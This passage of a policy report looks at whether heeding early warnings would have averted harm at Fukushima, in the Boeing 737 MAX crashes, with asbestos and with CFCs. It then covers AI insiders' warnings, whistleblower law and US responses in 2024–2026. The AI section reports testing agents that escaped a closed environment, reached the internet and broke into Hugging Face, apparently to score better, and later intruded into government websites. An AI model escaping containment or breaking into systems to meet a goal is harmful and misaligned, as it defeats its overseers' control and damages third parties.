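
| | Expected | 11 March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
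| Tsunami magnitude | About 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Depth of water near the main buildings | Up to 2.6 m | Up to 5.5 m |
| Where water would enter the main site | South-east side | South-east and east sides |

The judges thought a wall designed for the expected wave would have stood mainly on the south-east side, so a large amount of water would probably have come in anyway.

Mamoru Miura, the dissenting judge, thought the law required TEPCO to protect the plant while a sea wall was being built, for example by sealing the doors and other openings through which water could reach the emergency power equipment. A wall takes years to build, and he considered the plant to be in concrete and serious danger until it was finished. He thought the minister could have recognised the need for an order by about July 2003. That left more than seven and a half years before the tsunami, which was enough time for both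 the sealing and the wall.

The two sides disagreed about how to decide what TEPCO would have done. Hiroyuki Kanno, the presiding judge, relied on normal practice, writing that no expert seemed to have seriously argued for such extra protection before the accident. He compared the case to a hospital accident that would have been prevented by equipment that no hospital had. Miura answered that no regulation or guideline directed operators to rely on a wall. Japanese operators had protected reactors by putting them on ground they believed no wave would reach. Nobody had expected to learn that a working plant stood too low, so past practice gave little guidance on what to do then.

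Miura's argument is more convincing about what a careful regulator could have demanded than about whether the seals would have held. Some reactors in Japan and abroad already had some waterproofing, and sealing a room is much quicker than building a wall. But still water 5.5 metres deep presses on the bottom of a door about twice as hard as water 2.6 metres deep, and the moving wave would have added to that pressure. Miura, however, expected engineers to include a safety margin, and pointed out that the buildings' outer walls had survived without significant damage.

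TEPCO would also have had to seal the right rooms. Koichi Kusano, another judge, explained that some of the emergency generators depended on cooling pumps only 4 metres above the sea, and even the smaller tsunami that was expected might have disabled those pumps. Other generators were air-cooled, but the electrical panels for most of them were in the basement of a shared building. Sealing that basement might have kept some power available, while sealing only the reactor and turbine buildings might have achieved much less.

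Neither side spent long on the most drastic option, shutting the reactors down until the plant was safe. Reactor 4 was already shut for inspection when the tsunami struck, with its fuel in a storage pool. The fuel apparently stayed covered even though nobody added water to the pool for more than eight days. A shutdown still in force in March 2011 would therefore very probably have prevented the meltdowns. But if the minister had closed the plant in 2003 and TEPCO had finished the wall in 2009, the reactors would have been running again by then, behind a wall that was probably inadequate.

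Kusano also asked what would have happened if the tsunami had been only as large as the committee had warned. The milder earthquake would probably have left the outside power supply working, and the water would have come in mainly at one corner of the site. Kusano concluded that, even without new protection, there would quite possibly have been no serious accident. On this reasoning, an order would not have been enough to protect the plant from the real tsunami, and the smaller one would not have required it. Avoiding an accident in the smaller tsunami would still have depended partly on luck, as Kusano recognised with some horror. On the day of the earthquake, for example, reactor 3 happened to be drawing its power through reactor 2 because of construction work.

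The ruling leaves open whether an order would have been worthwhile. To win compensation, the residents had to show that action by the minister would have prevented the accident. In 2020, a lower court had presumed that the measures they proposed would have worked unless the government could show otherwise. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption and found a considerable possibility that a similar accident would have occurred anyway. A measure with, say, a 30 percent chance of preventing a meltdown would fail the court's test, but it could still have been well worth ordering. The majority did not decide whether the minister should have acted. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that some experts criticised the court for passing over major issues.

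Less than a month later, a Tokyo court reached a different conclusion about the company. It ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13 trillion yen, finding that they could have prevented the disaster by taking the scientific data more seriously (Yamaguchi, 2022, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*). The Tokyo High Court overturned this ruling in June 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge said that the massive tsunami was "not foreseeable" and that the 2002 assessment was not a sufficient basis for rapid construction work. Newsday reported that three months earlier the Supreme Court had acquitted two of the executives of criminal negligence, also finding that they could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size.

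The 2025 decisions mainly concern what the executives could have foreseen, not whether sealed doors would have worked, though they are sometimes treated as further proof that nobody could have prevented the accident. Later rulings on the government's liability also add little evidence. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court again found that regulation could hardly have averted the accident, according to *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. A plaintiff complained that courts had simply followed the 2022 decision ever since. If so, the later rulings do not strengthen the evidence from that decision.

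### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could cause software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

Heeding a warning made before the first crash could have saved all 346 people who died, while heeding one made after it could have saved only those on the second aircraft. One early sign came from a 2012 simulator test, described in the House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and found the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. If the FAA had known and had required the software to compare two sensors, as the eventual repair did, both crashes would probably have been avoided. But someone at the FAA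 would first have had to recognise the importance of one test result among all the others in the approval of a new aircraft.

After the first crash, the FAA had a much clearer warning and responded quickly. According to FlightGlobal, it issued a directive on 7 November. The directive reminded pilots how to regain control but did not mention MCAS by name. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA also carried out a risk analysis, which estimated that without any changes an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft at once.

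Fifteen crashes in 45 years sounds like one every three years. But the FAA's figure was for a fleet of thousands, and airlines were flying only about 350 of the aircraft that winter. If a permanent repair took ten months, the expected number of fatal accidents before it was ready was

15.4 / (4,800 × 45) × 350 × (10 / 12) ≈ 0.02

or about a 1 in 50 chance of another crash. This assumes that all 4,800 aircraft fly for the full 45 years. If they averaged half that, the risk per aircraft would double, and the chance would be about 1 in 25. With around 170 people on each flight, the expected toll was between three and seven deaths. A regulator who believed these figures could reasonably have hesitated to ground every aircraft for most of a year.

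The main problem was the figures. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 out of 100 crews to follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds. If ten crews in 100 had failed instead of one, and accidents had risen in proportion, the chance of another crash within ten months would have been about 1 in 5.

The FAA could have found reason to doubt its estimate before the second crash. By October 2018, airlines had flown the aircraft for no more than about 200 aircraft-years. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1.4 percent, yet one had just happened. The FAA does these analyses after something has gone wrong, so some will follow a freak accident. Even so, the low probability should have prompted the FAA to look more closely at the assumption about pilots, especially as one of Boeing's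 own pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond.

The 737 MAX's actual record was far worse than the estimate. When authorities grounded it, it had suffered about two catastrophic accidents per million flights, according to industry estimates in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The previous model's rate was one per ten million. At five flights a day, 350 aircraft would make about 530,000 flights in ten months, which at the MAX's rate implies roughly one more crash. That rate includes the second crash, so nobody could have made this calculation in December 2018.

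Aerospace America reports that Steve Dickson, who later headed the FAA, defended the decision not to ground the aircraft by saying the agency had believed the November directive was sufficient. By this report's definitions, the FAA heeded the warning but did too little, a failure at the last of the six stages.

Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in December would have prevented the Ethiopian Airlines crash if that airline had also stopped flying it. The FAA told Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that both crashes happened outside the United States, and an American order would not have bound Ethiopian Airlines directly. But other countries normally follow the authority that approved an aircraft's design, so Ethiopia would very probably have grounded its own.

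### Asbestos and the ozone layer

When a hazard harms thousands of people over decades, researchers can estimate how much harm heeding a warning would have prevented without reconstructing a particular event. They estimate how many people would have breathed less of a substance and apply the known risk. The total can be fairly reliable even though they seldom know which individuals would have been spared.

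The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. In their asbestos chapter, Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030, and avoided about €19 billion of the €30 billion cost of building work and compensation. I think 1965 is a fair date for the comparison because most experts had accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma by then.

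About 18,600 people, or 35 percent, would have fallen ill even with the earlier ban. Many had breathed the dust by 1965, and asbestos already in buildings would have stayed there. The 34,000 figure is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on how quickly builders would have stopped using asbestos and how safe the replacements were. It could be wrong by several thousand without changing the conclusion that the delay did great harm.

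The best example of a warning that governments heeded concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy a great many molecules of ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. Molina and Rowland did not work for the manufacturers, so they count as insiders only because they understood the chemistry.

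The United States responded early, banning most CFC aerosols within a few years. Most other countries waited until after British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, after damage to the ozone layer had begun but before most of the expected harm to people. They later strengthened the treaty into a phase-out.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated the chemistry and circulation of the atmosphere in a world without the controls, assuming that production of ozone-destroying gases would have kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, as Live Science's *Climate Success Story* reports. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about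 2053, then collapsed to almost nothing within five years. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitude summer.

*It's official*, a post on a geology blog, points out that the simulation omits the sea-surface warming that the extra CFCs would have caused as powerful greenhouse gases. But the basic chemistry is well established, and CFC concentrations have fallen since the treaty, as scientists predicted.

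A bigger problem is that the simulation compares the Montreal Protocol with no treaty at all. Governments would hardly have let production grow until 2065 while people sunburned in half the usual time. The realistic alternative is a treaty perhaps ten or twenty years later, so the simulation exaggerates how much the Protocol achieved. Delay would still have done harm, because at 3 percent growth annual production would have been about a third higher after ten years, and the main CFCs stay in the air for half a century or more.

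The treaty's success also looks more certain now than it could have in 1987. Richard Stolarski, one of the scientists behind the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work so well. A careful forecast at the time would have allowed for more cheating and delay than occurred.

### Leó Szilárd and warnings that go astray

The physicist Leó Szilárd worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In 2015 MIRI, an AI safety institute, published a study by the researcher Katja Grace of what his efforts had achieved. *New report*, MIRI's summary of the study, says the effects were often different from what he intended.

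In 1934 Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more. It isn't clear whether he wanted to keep the idea secret or interest the military in it, but Grace found that the patent did neither. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, the British War Office turned down his request for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936. Officials did not pursue the idea.

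The British lack of interest in Szilárd's patent was reasonable. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the patent relied on a type of nuclear reaction that nobody had found. Szilárd wanted to start testing with the wrong elements, and he had no experimental support for his speculations. Even if the British had paid for the research, Wellerstein doubted that Szilárd was a good enough experimenter to say how it would have turned out. Scientists did not discover nuclear fission, the reaction that would work, until late 1938.

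Szilárd then asked physicists to stop publishing results that could help Germany build a bomb. American, British and Danish scientists agreed not to publish on chain reactions. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused, and published a measurement suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. Grace concluded that this paper led several countries to start weapons programmes. She thought Szilárd's campaign had probably slowed the German programme on average, but may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

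The campaign also had a lasting effect that Szilárd probably did not expect. According to Wellerstein, it got physicists thinking about weapons and created their first serious system for reviewing papers for security. That system, which its founders had expected to be temporary, developed into the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

Szilárd's best-known warning is the 1939 letter in which he and Albert Einstein told President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs and suggested that the United States look into them too. Roosevelt set up a committee, so by the definition used here he heeded the warning. But Grace and Wellerstein doubt that the committee did much to speed up the American bomb. Wellerstein thinks the turning point was a 1941 British report, which concluded that a bomb might not be very hard for the Americans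 to build. The chair of the American committee did not pass the report on, and a British visitor had to persuade senior scientists in person.

Wellerstein's conclusion is a counterfactual, and he calls it speculative. If he is wrong and the letter did matter, it helped a different country create the weapon it warned about. A warning that a rival may build something dangerous can easily have this effect, because the listener also learns that the thing may be possible.

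### How firmly each counterfactual holds

The table ranks the possible actions by how likely they were to reduce the harm. Fukushima appears three times because that likelihood depends heavily on what the minister would have ordered.

| Action | Would it have reduced the harm? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ground the 737 MAX in December 2018 | Almost certainly | Whether Ethiopia would have followed |
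| Control CFCs, as governments did | Almost certainly | How much later they would otherwise have acted |
| Ban asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 | Almost certainly | The exact number of people spared |
| Keep Fukushima's reactors shut until March 2011 | Very probably | Whether any minister would have kept them shut for so long |
| Make the DC-10 door repairs compulsory in 1972 | Probably | False inspection records |
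| Seal Fukushima's emergency power rooms | Probably | Whether the seals would have held, and in the right rooms |
| Build a sea wall for the wave estimated in 2008 | Probably not | How far the wall would have covered the east side |
| Fund Szilárd's research in 1934 | Nobody can tell | What he would have found, and who would have used it |

The actions near the top remove the source of the danger, while those lower down leave it in place and rely on a barrier or on people following instructions. The stronger measures are not always the right choice, because they are usually also the most expensive, and officials have to choose before they know whether the warning is correct. A minister in 2003 could have justified waterproof doors far more easily than shutting down four reactors for eight years, even though the shutdown was more likely to work.

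## What AI insiders warned of and how governments responded

People who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, began warning the public in an organised way in 2024. They first asked for permission to speak, which, like the waterproof doors at Fukushima, would have been inexpensive.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". It mentioned dangers ranging from misinformation to a loss of control over AI that might end in human extinction, but most of it was about contracts. The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns, except to the very companies" that might be failing to address them. Six signed anonymously, The Hill reported.

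The letter was therefore mainly about the first of the six stages, getting a warning out of the firm. It described what might happen but gave no dates or probabilities, so officials would have had little information to check it with.

William Saunders, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, gave a more specific warning when he and three other former insiders testified to a US Senate judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let hundreds of its engineers steal its most advanced models. An inspector with access to the company's systems could have confirmed or refuted this, much as federal inspectors did with Theranos's laboratory records. But no federal agency had the job of inspecting AI developers, and Congress, which could have created one, passed no law in response.

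### California's veto and second attempt

California came much closer to acting. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over certain catastrophic harms. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

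Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He accepted in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, but objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and might give the public false confidence about smaller ones. The warning had passed four stages and failed at the fifth, official action, because the governor disliked the remedy.

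Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In their final report, in June 2025, they recommended more transparency from developers, outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Clarke and Eddy are often right to be wary of officials who answer a warning with further study. In this case the study took about nine months, and Newsom signed SB 53 into law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

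SB 53 is much weaker than the bill he had rejected. It makes developers disclose how they manage serious risks, but it gives California no power to hold back a model. By this report's definitions, the state heeded the insiders' warnings, but whether it did enough remains an open question.

### What the new rules protect and require

Under SB 53, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Most of the law's definitions of an incident involve death or bodily injury, so developers may not have to report a serious near miss.

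The law also protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The employee does not have to show that the company broke a law, so the law protects some people who warn of lawful dangers and whom earlier American statutes did not cover.

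But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It may not protect an engineer who trains models and is frightened by them, and it does not protect anyone who goes to the press. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised figures each year on the reports received. Researchers will then know how many warnings were made, but probably not how many were correct.

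In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel where insiders can anonymously report breaches of the EU's AI Act. The EU whistleblower directive covers only reports of breaches, but that limit matters less here because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who believes that a company is ignoring such a risk can report the neglect as a breach.

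The United States has no national equivalent for private AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect staff who report a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if it involves no violation, and would let them complain of retaliation to the Labor Department and then go to court. Eighteen months later, whistleblower protection was still among the proposals of Scott Wiener, an incoming member of Congress who wrote both California bills, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The House of Representatives did pass a defence bill in July 2026 that would protect people who report AI incidents within the Pentagon.

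### Twenty-two whistleblowers

AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has published the most complete collection of their cases. It identified more than 70 at AI and technology companies and, by March 2026, had written up 22 that concerned AI safety or the frontier developers. Six of the 22 name the whistleblower, and AIWI credits two of those six with significantly influencing legislation. It says the "Right to Warn" letter and one of its signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, helped bring about SB 53, and Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook contributed to the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act.

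The figure of two out of six can't be used to estimate how often governments heed warnings, because AIWI chose the cases from those that had already become public, and the named ones are mostly famous. The sample of notable whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied has the same problem. AIWI also invited the whistleblowers to review their own case studies but did not contact the companies.

The claims of influence are also overstated. Haugen went public in the autumn of 2021, after the European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft of its online safety bill in May 2021. She may well have strengthened both laws, but she did not start either. Her disclosures also concerned harm already under way from Facebook's products, so they were not an early warning. The link between "Right to Warn" and SB 53 is closer, but Wiener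 had introduced SB 1047 four months before the letter appeared.

AIWI also reports that every named case had some effect on the company. But it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect, and any case famous enough to be included would almost certainly have drawn scrutiny. The changes to products are more informative. Google dropped a product after Jack Poulson objected to it, and Microsoft altered an image generator after Shane Jones complained about it. Both men raised their concerns inside their companies before going outside.

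The anonymous cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, include claims that an inspector could have checked quickly. One is that a developer had cut the safety testing of its flagship models from months to days, and another is that xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. AIWI also describes a tool that OpenAI built to work out which employees had seen leaked information. If that account is right, some warnings probably never left the firm and will be missing from any collection of cases.

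### The summer of 2026

The US government acted against two frontier models before the best-known AI incident of the year. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. That month the administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw models from the public (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

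This is probably the best AI example for the view that regulators act early when law and evidence allow it. Officials had an existing legal power and evidence of how well the models could hack. However, they do not seem to have been responding to an insider's warning. The power was also designed for another purpose, and Fortune reported that the administration used it with few rules and little transparency. The administration lifted the controls on Anthropic around the start of July.

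The incident came a few weeks later, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards deliberately left off. Agents running on the models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to do better on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the episode shook even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading advocate of rapid progress. He said it had forced the company to pause training and that developers might have to pace their work.

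The break-in harmed at least two companies but did not cause the far larger harms that insiders had been describing. It was a near miss, like the loss of the DC-10's cargo door over Windsor.

Some OpenAI employees may have foreseen what happened in July. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a late September report in *The New York Times* that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If those employees spoke up before July, they gave the most specific early warnings in the AI record. The warnings did not get past the executives, and no regulator had a chance to heed them.

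Congress responded to the break-in within days. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that they cited OpenAI's disclosure when they announced the bill. Senator Mark Warner's separate bill appeared on the same day as the disclosure, too soon to have been inspired by it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) set out the sequence in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

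On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,000 signatures that day and nearly 1,400 by September. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* lists among the signatories Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Most whistleblowers speak against their employer's wishes, but this letter had the support of senior people at three of the companies.

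The letter warned of a real risk that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this means preparing to be able to slow down later, not slowing down now. Some press accounts missed the distinction, including a CNN report republished by KSL that described the signatories as urging the government to regulate the technology and slow its pace.

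The letter reached the right government and contained a clear request, but there is little sign that officials acted on it. In August the White House met with several AI companies about a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. That system came from the June executive order, so the letter cannot have prompted it.

### Jacob Coxon and the numbers

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on the social network X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best human minds. He feared that AI systems would design their own, more capable successors until nobody could control them.

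Coxon was fairly junior, and the post might have attracted little notice if a more senior colleague had not agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

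Press accounts of this figure conflict. The CNN report says that Hubinger put the chance at *under* 10 percent, apparently because of a misread ">" sign. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports it correctly. The error matters a great deal under the decision rule *p* × *L* > *C*, because a figure below 10 percent could be 1 percent or practically zero, while Hubinger had set 10 percent as a minimum.

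Hubinger soon qualified his warning in a follow-up post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, calling the risk from present models low and saying he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. His warning was therefore early in the strict sense, because it concerned systems that did not yet exist.

Coxon's statements are also easy to misquote. In September he wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which describes what they think is possible without giving a probability. This time frame is also shorter than Hubinger's, since the decade ends in about four years and Hubinger was talking about the next ten. In October Coxon told the New York City Council that he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control of these AIs" on the current path. The Korea Times' *'Reckless'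 AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* quotes him as adding that this "could end in human extinction", but he gave no odds for extinction.

An official could not have checked any of these probabilities. They are judgments, like the private estimates of the experts who met about swine flu in March 1976, although Hubinger published his. The supporting claims were easier to check. Anyone with access to Anthropic could ask to see its plan for aligning superintelligence, and the head of the relevant team had just confirmed in public that there wasn't one. The two colleagues who agreed were not independent witnesses, since they had seen much of the same evidence at the same company. But Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at their competitor OpenAI, had also called for "extreme caution" that month.

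David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned about three weeks after Coxon and explained why in *The Atlantic*. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* says that he had overseen these reports for twelve frontier model launches. Robinson criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards, because the failures will become more serious as models become more capable. He did not give a probability for such failures. He asked AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted researchers, before anyone builds much more capable models, to find ways of ensuring that those models make safe choices when unobserved.

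According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI answered that it holds models back or pauses training when it needs to. It had done both in the last week of September. That is some evidence against Robinson, but OpenAI paused because its agents had just broken into government websites, and reacting after such an incident is more or less what he complained about.

### What Washington did

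American lawmakers reacted more widely to Coxon's warning than to earlier ones from AI staff, according to *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters article carried by BNN Bloomberg. Several who rarely spoke about AI called for new rules, and one Republican asked for a special session of the House. Senator Ted Cruz responded by mentioning a bill he was writing with two colleagues, but that work was already under way. One of the two, Senate majority leader John Thune, had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

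Solender (2026) found in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had revived existing bills, but lawmakers often preferred to cite incidents. When Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to test AI systems, they wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. A hacked website is harder for sceptical colleagues to dismiss than a forecast, even one from a good researcher.

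None of this produced a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess. In the Senate, John Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring a company-controlled kill switch, and said a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. By 29 September, Cruz and his Democratic partner, Amy Klobuchar, said their talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

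On 14 September Trump rejected the warning, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded regulation that would bankrupt them. The question is reasonable, but he drew the wrong conclusion, because people are usually more believable when they say something that could cost them money. A better objection is that large companies can often afford rules that would ruin their smaller rivals. That might explain some of what the chief executives said, but it hardly explains why Coxon left the industry.

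Fifteen days later Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The companies promised internal controls, teams dedicated to oversight, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord was aimed at the danger, but it followed a month of both warnings and incidents, and it is hard to say which led to it. It was also voluntary, so a company that breaks its promises breaks no law, just as airlines broke none when they ignored McDonnell Douglas's bulletins about the DC-10's door.

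Companies can't easily replace the government here, even if they want to. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed the same day. Within about a week, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating. Whatever its merits, the case helps explain why the employees had asked for the government's support in their July letter.

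In October the administration set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while testing AI agents, including keeping monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) covers all three actions. Unlike most of the federal response, the subpoenas are binding, but they belong to the investigation stage.

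### Warnings, incidents and the order of events

A government that acts after a warning may be responding to something else, so the table lists each main measure of 2026 with what came shortly before it.

| Measure | Date | What it would do or does | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | June | Requires audits and incident reports; lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model | Two years of insider warnings, but not yet the break-in |
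| Secure AI Development Act (federal bill) | 21 July | Sets up testing before release and voluntary incident reports | Hugging Face's disclosure five days earlier |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | 23 July | Makes developers keep a means of shutdown; lets Homeland Security order its use | OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, which the sponsors cited |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California laws) | Signed 9 September | Set up state systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors | Coxon's post the day before, but legislators had already passed both |
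| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (federal bill) | September | Bars the release of superintelligence; pauses advanced development until a new agency exists | Both warnings and incidents |
| Industry accord | 29 September | Voluntary controls and audits | Both warnings and incidents |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | 16 November | Asks a court to hold the company responsible | The July break-in |

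Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act nearly seven weeks before Coxon spoke, but of these measures it is the easiest to mistake for a response to Coxon, because Lieu promoted it heavily in September. California's suit is just as clearly a response to an incident. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a court agrees, developers will have a stronger financial reason to listen to their own staff, because a dismissed warning would help show that they could have foreseen the harm.

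The FRONTIER Act is the best evidence that American legislators were responding to more than the break-in, because Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it the month before. But a bill is only a proposal, so introducing one does not count as heeding a warning under the definition used here.

The bills also differ in whether officials could act before harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Kill Switch Act is less clear. A statement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), says that Homeland Security could order the shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Crowell & Moring instead describe a power that applies when systems do cause certain catastrophic incidents, so on their reading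 the government would have to wait for such an incident before acting. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* similarly describes orders in proportion to an incident. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

Even the FRONTIER Act leaves the burden of proof with the government, and its "imminent" standard is hard to meet for a danger that insiders expect to develop over several years. Commerce could not easily have used this power based on Hubinger's posts, which described the risk from present models as low. The superintelligence ban would shift the burden to developers, who would have to wait until a new agency was in place to protect the public. It would also be by far the most expensive of these measures if the warnings proved wrong.

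Anthropic has proposed something weaker than any of them. In October it circulated a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model, but only if the model was foreseeably about to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The draft would also have overridden SB 53. Safety advocates objected strongly, and the company said it would revise the part on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. Also in October, Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list almost any conceivable risk in such documents to avoid being sued, so the statement adds little to what its staff had said, but it does make the draft harder to take seriously as a response to a risk of that size.

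### Other governments

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but it needs developers' permission to do so. A government spokesperson told CBS News that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. However, Anthropic had not given its latest model at the time, Claude Mythos 5.1, to any security organisation outside the United States, so the institute, despite its expertise, could not have tested that model to check an insider's warning about it.

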